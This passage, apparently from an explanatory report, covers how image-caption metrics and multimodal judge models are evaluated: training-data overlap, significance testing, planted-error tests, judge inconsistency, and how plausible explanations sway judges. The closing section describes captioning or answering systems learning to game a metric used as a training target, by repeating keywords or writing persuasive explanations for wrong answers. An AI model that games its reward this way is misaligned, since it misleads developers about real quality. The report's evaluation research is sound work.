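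DENEB gained much less, although its training set also contains test ratings. Its extra gain on duplicates was 0.3 points (interval −0.1 to 0.8) and stayed below one point throughout training. Repetition is probably part of the reason, since Spica stores a duplicated caption 6.4 times on average, once per rating, while Nebula stores it only once. The type of model also matters. A small neural network gained 8.4 points from the duplicates in Spica and 3.2 from those in Nebula, but a simple linear model gained only about two points from either. The amount of overlap therefore doesn't show how much a particular score is inflated.

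Zhang and colleagues say these results are consistent with memorization but do not prove it, because the experiment was not randomized. They also "do not claim that published results are wrong." The papers that introduced the four metrics tested each one on collections that barely overlap with its training data. For example, Hirano and colleagues tested Pearl on Nebula, Composite and Flickr8k, but not on Polaris.

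Comparisons of metrics across collections can be skewed when test entries also appear in a metric's training data. The papers on DENEB, Pearl and Rigel all use Polos as a comparison on the Nebula test set, a quarter of which is in Polos's training data. A model with the same design gained 1.7 points there from the duplicates. The overlap would raise Polos's score, so it doesn't undermine the claim that the newer metrics are better. EXPERT, a later judge model, is more worrying. Its developers trained it on both Polaris and Nebula and reported results on both test sets, but its training files include half of the Polaris test entries. Zhang and colleagues didn't retrain EXPERT, so nobody knows whether this raised its score.

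### Which differences are larger than chance

Even without duplicates, one metric may beat another only because the test set happened to contain images that suited it. A paired bootstrap test estimates how likely this is. A program draws images at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and calculates tau for both metrics on the same draw. It does this thousands of times, recording the difference each time. If the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero, the lead is significant. Zhang and colleagues drew whole images with all their captions, because ratings of the same image aren't independent.

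Using the same draws for both metrics makes the test much more sensitive, because an easy set of images raises both scores. Suppose each metric's tau has a standard deviation of one point across draws, and the two taus have a correlation of 0.9. The standard deviation of their difference is √(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9), or 0.45 points, so a lead of 0.9 points is significant. If we treated the two scores as independent, the standard deviation would be 1.41 points, and a lead would have to be about 2.8 points to be significant.

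Testing many metrics also produces false findings by chance. The 31 metrics that Zhang and colleagues ranked on Polaris form 465 pairs. If all the metrics were equally good, about 23 pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. Holm's correction sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and requires the smallest to be below 0.05/465, the next below 0.05/464, and so on until one fails. This keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%.

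The next table gives the results after this correction. The eight best metrics on each test set form 28 pairs. The leading group consists of the top metric and any others that are not significantly worse.

| Test set | Significant differences among the eight best | Metrics in the leading group |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris | 12 of 28 | 3 |
| Spica | 10 of 28 | 3 |
| Nebula | 1 of 28 | 7 |
| Flickr8k-Expert | 15 of 28 | 1 |
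| Composite | 20 of 28 | 2 |
| Flickr8k-CF | 12 of 28 | 3 |

A ranking of seven metrics on Nebula would therefore mostly reflect chance. Polos, DENEB and Pearl are also hard to rank on the newer collections, where only one of the nine differences between them is significant, a 1.3-point lead for Polos over Pearl on Polaris. On the older collections, eight of nine are significant, and the order is always Pearl, DENEB, Polos. Similar results on Nebula and Spica shouldn't count as two separate confirmations, because Spica's test set includes nearly all of Nebula's test captions.

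### A simple formula and a new ranking

Zhang and colleagues also compared the trained metrics with a ridge regression, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and is fitted with a penalty that keeps the weights small. The inputs were embeddings of the image, the caption and the references. The researchers took these embeddings from existing networks, including SigLIP, without training the networks further.

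This simple formula ranked fourth on all three newer test sets, ahead of Polos, DENEB and Pearl. Across all six test sets, it was significantly better in eight of the 18 comparisons with those metrics and significantly worse in one. Some of its advantage comes from SigLIP, which is newer than the network Polos uses. With the same embeddings as Polos, the formula did about as well as Polos on the newer sets. The more elaborate design of Polos apparently adds little there, so anyone proposing a trained metric should show that it beats a linear formula with the same inputs.

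The full ranking covered 33 metrics, although some had no rank on the newer collections. The table shows the positions of eight of them.

| Metric | Polaris | Spica | Nebula | Flickr8k-Expert | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL judge with references | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 4 |
| Qwen judge (8B) with references | 2 | 2 | 2 | 23 | 2 |
| Ridge regression (SigLIP) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| Polos | 7 | 10 | 12 | 20 | 17 |
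| DENEB | 10 | 7 | 7 | 12 | 13 |
| Pearl | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| Rigel without references | – | – | – | 1 | 6 |
| Rigel with references | – | – | – | 2 | 1 |

Duplicates in the training data can greatly affect a metric's rank. Pearl comes 12th on Polaris when the duplicates are removed from the Spica training set, but with the full set it would have beaten every ranked metric in 99.8% of the bootstrap draws.

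The developers of the leading judges don't publish a full list of their training images, so the training data may include some of the photographs with their reference captions. Zhang and colleagues think the training data is much less likely to include the human scores.

The researchers propose five rules for future comparisons:

1. Rank a trained metric only if its training data contain no entries from the test set. If no such version exists, show its score without a rank.
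2. Report tau for all captions and, separately, for those above the lowest human score. Where captions have several ratings, also report how often the metric prefers the same one of two captions as people do.
3. Use paired tests, correct for the number of comparisons, and say which metrics are not significantly behind the first.
4. Train each metric at least three times and explain how the final version was chosen.
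5. Include the human baseline for the same captions.

The fourth rule addresses a large source of variation, since Pearl's tau on Flickr8k-Expert differed by up to five points between passes of a single training run. Rigel has no rank on the newer collections because of the first rule. Its only public version was trained on the full Spica set, so nobody outside the team can produce a clean one. Developers of new metrics can avoid this by filtering their training data with the published lists of duplicates.

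### Tests with one planted mistake

A clean test set can still lack the mistakes that matter to a metric's users, such as one wrong detail in an otherwise correct caption. Researchers can plant such errors to test directly whether the metric detects them.

In *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*, Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017) replaced one noun in a correct caption with a related but wrong one, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle". They replaced only objects that at least two people had mentioned, and never used a replacement that was also in the photograph. For each image, they kept only the false caption that a captioning system rated most likely. The test set has 99,480 pairs of a true and a false caption.

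A metric is right on a FOIL pair if it gives the true caption the higher score. *RIGEL* (Koyama, Matsuda and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with one reference per image, BLEU was right on 66.5% of pairs, Polos on 93.3%, Pearl on 96.5% and Rigel on 99.1%. FOIL is therefore nearly useless for comparing the best current metrics. In the original study, the majority vote of three people classified 92.9% of captions correctly, but this doesn't show that these metrics beat people, who saw one caption at a time, which is harder than choosing between two.

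FOIL uses photographs from COCO, which covers a limited set of object types. To test other objects, *ALOHa* (2024) introduced nocaps-FOIL, which has the same kind of planted mistake in captions from a more varied collection. CHAIR, an older metric, looks for words from a fixed list of COCO objects. It did better on FOIL than the paper's new metric, also called ALOHa, but found none of the false objects in nocaps-FOIL. Its good result on FOIL depended on knowing in advance which objects could appear.

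### BEiTScore and the limits of human ratings

*BEiTScore* (Gomes, Martins and Zerva, 2026) argues that correlation with human ratings is not enough to test a caption metric. Most rated captions are short, and the ratings mainly reflect how well the whole caption fits the image. A metric can therefore correlate well with the ratings but miss a swapped colour or a wrong number.

Their own metric, BEiTScore, provides a test of this argument. They trained it in two stages, first to distinguish true captions from false ones with planted errors, including wrong objects, wrong counts and swapped roles, and then to predict human ratings. For comparison, they also trained a version without the first stage. The table includes both versions and three other metrics. Its first two columns of figures show Kendall's tau, and the rest show percentages.

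| Metric | Polaris | Flickr8k-Expert | nocaps-FOIL | Winoground | Long captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiTScore | 0.63 | 0.60 | 87.3 | 34.5 | 90.7 |
| BEiTScore without error training | 0.62 | 0.58 | 72.5 | 27.0 | 73.7 |
| EXPERT | 0.61 | 0.57 | 91.1 | 28.3 | 94.3 |
| VQAScore | 0.52 | 0.41 | 88.0 | 44.8 | 86.1 |
| CLIPScore | 0.53 | 0.52 | 70.0 | 8.5 | 0.0 |

Removing the error training lowered tau on the human ratings by one or two points, but lowered the result on nocaps-FOIL by almost 15. A team that looked only at correlations might have concluded that this first stage was not worthwhile.

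The nocaps-FOIL figures are average precision, which is 100 only if every false caption scores below every true one, even across different photographs. When choosing between two captions of the same photograph, the version without error training was still right 95.8% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the full version. So the error training mattered most for rejecting false captions with a single cutoff.

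BEiTScore's training also gave it practice at this kind of test, because the first stage included captions based on FOIL. Winoground is a more independent check. Each item has two images and two captions that contain the same words in a different order, and a metric gets credit only if it matches them correctly in every combination. The error training raised BEiTScore's result there too, but by only 7.5 points, and people score 85.5%.

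For the long captions, Gomes and colleagues had GPT-4o write false versions with the mistake late in the text. CLIPScore reads only the first 77 tokens (words or parts of words), so it gave the true and false versions the same score and got every pair wrong. Rated collections of short captions could not have revealed this failure.

Relying on planted errors alone would also be a mistake. VQAScore, which uses a model's answer to whether an image shows what the text describes, had the best Winoground result in the table but the lowest correlation with human ratings. A metric that detects swapped words isn't necessarily good at measuring how complete or useful a caption is. Planted errors also don't show how often real systems make each kind of mistake, so they can't replace a sample of actual output.

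BEiTScore's correlations in the table may be too high, because Gomes and colleagues trained it on the official training sets of both Polaris and Nebula, and each training set overlaps with the other dataset's test set. Zhang and colleagues point out this overlap but did not measure whether it raised BEiTScore's results.

### Explanations that mislead judge models

Many systems now explain their answers, and a judge model usually receives the explanation along with the answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested how the explanation affects the verdict by changing only the explanation and keeping the image, question and answer the same. They used 250 questions about medical images, charts and other pictures, and 14 judge models that were given the image but no reference.

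The main part of the study had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. The table gives the average rejection rates for the 14 judges.

| Text accompanying the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

An ordinary explanation misled the judges about as much as an argument written to persuade. The explanations mainly made judges more willing to accept any answer. Judges rejected fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points and Youden's *J* fell only from 0.19 to 0.17.

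This can still distort a comparison of systems. Suppose two systems both give these 180 answers, of which 47% are right, but only one adds plain explanations. Based on the averages in the table, the judges would accept about 67% of the answers without explanations and 78% with them. A developer could easily mistake that 12-point gap for better performance.

The content of the explanation mattered. Text with no specifics about the answer made judges slightly stricter, and an explanation copied from another question made them much stricter. The effect of explanations on wrong answers also varied between judges. It was about 20 points for the open models, but two of the six commercial models rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

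The judges found these questions hard, answering only 52% correctly when asked directly. On 70 easier questions, they answered 93% correctly and rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers. Persuasive arguments lowered the rejection rate to 77%, so knowing the right answer reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

Telling the judge to be strict, or to answer the question itself before judging, helped on average. But the strict instruction raised one judge's rejection rate for wrong answers by 23 points and lowered another's by one point. If only the final answer matters, it is safer to remove the explanation before judging. If users also see the explanation, the human-rated sample should include explanations for both right and wrong answers.

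### The same judge asked again

A judge model can also give different verdicts on the same input, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each with identical instructions. The tasks included deciding whether a summary was consistent with an article and choosing the better of two conversations. They measured each judge's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha.

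| Judge | Alpha, summaries | Alpha, conversations | Balanced accuracy, one run | Balanced accuracy, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (smaller version) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% |

Even the most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of the conversations. But its overall accuracy on summaries hardly varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Changes between runs therefore matter more for filtering individual predictions than for ranking systems.

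A majority vote of three runs improved accuracy for every judge. Haldar and Hockenmaier also report that accuracy fell when they switched off the random choice of words, which makes a judge repeat its verdict exactly. The evidence for this is weak, because the drops were 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than one standard deviation between ordinary runs. A single repeatable verdict is also no more likely to be right than one from an ordinary run, and it hides how close the decision was.

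For graded scores, a standard formula predicts how much averaging helps. Let *r* be the reliability of one run, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between predictions and not from differences between runs. The reliability of the average of *k* runs is then

*k*·*r* / (1 + (*k* − 1)·*r*)

*Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 solutions to a spaceflight problem five times each. A single run had a reliability of 0.75, and the average of five runs had 0.94, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. The same formula gives about 0.90 for three runs. With only 20 solutions, the interval for the single-run reliability was wide, from 0.59 to 0.87.

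Both studies used text and older models, so their figures may not apply to a current judge that takes images as input. The figures are easy to measure again because this requires no human ratings, but a judge's verdicts can be consistent and still be wrong.

### New versions and similar models

Companies update and withdraw the models they offer online. Zhang and colleagues left these models out of their ranking of judges, mainly because nobody could repeat the measurements later. A newer model may well be a better judge, but it can make different errors. Cai and colleagues found that plain explanations led GPT-5.4 to reject eight fewer of the 96 wrong answers and GPT-5.6 Luna to reject ten more.

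Small technical choices also affect agreement. The InternVL judge sometimes starts writing out its reasoning before giving a score. Zhang and colleagues compared reading the score probabilities straight away with inserting an empty reasoning section first. On Flickr8k-Expert, inserting the empty section raised tau by 2.4 to 3.0 points, which is more than the difference between some judges. On the other collections, it changed tau by at most 0.6 points. A report should therefore give the exact model version, the full instruction and the method of reading the score.

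Judge models may also give higher scores to text from models like themselves. Hirano and colleagues cite earlier studies that found this bias, and give it as a reason for building Pearl without a large language model. But the LLaMA judge in *CUS-QA* slightly underrated its own model's answers to Czech text questions. Zhang and colleagues say their caption collections can't be used to test for this bias.

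To test whether a judge model favors output from its own model family, researchers need human ratings of output from that family and from others. If the judge scores its own family's output six points higher than people do, and other output one point higher, its bias is five points. A high score for its own family is not enough to show bias, because that family's output might be better.

### When to repeat the test

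A new task always needs a new test of whether the metric agrees with human judgement, even if the metric and the images stay the same. So does a new subject, such as medical images, where the mistakes are different.

New kinds of systems also need new human ratings. If earlier systems gave one-word answers and the new one writes a paragraph with reasons, the metric's past agreement with human raters is weak evidence of how well it will score the new system. Researchers don't have to repeat the whole study at first, since human ratings of a random sample of outputs from the old and new systems can show whether the metric's error rates have changed.

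When only the judge's version changes, the old human ratings are still valid, so the team can run the new version on the same predictions. This comparison should be paired. Suppose the old version matched people on 180 of 200 predictions and the new one matches on 172. If the old version alone matched people on 14 predictions and the new version alone on six, the *p*-value is about 0.12, so 200 predictions aren't enough to show that the new version is worse. Teams should also keep some rated predictions private, since published ones may end up in the next model's training data.

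Testing agreement on new data is most urgent when developers use a metric as a training target. Training rewards any output that raises the score, including output the metric overrates. Gomes and colleagues note that repeating keywords can raise the scores of many CLIP-based metrics without making the caption more accurate, so a captioning system trained on such a metric could learn to repeat itself. A system trained on scores from one of the judges in Cai and colleagues' study could learn to write convincing explanations for wrong answers. Human ratings collected before training can't reveal these problems, because the system had not yet learned to produce such output. People need to rate new samples at intervals during training, and if the metric's scores keep rising while the human ratings do not, developers should stop using the metric as the target.
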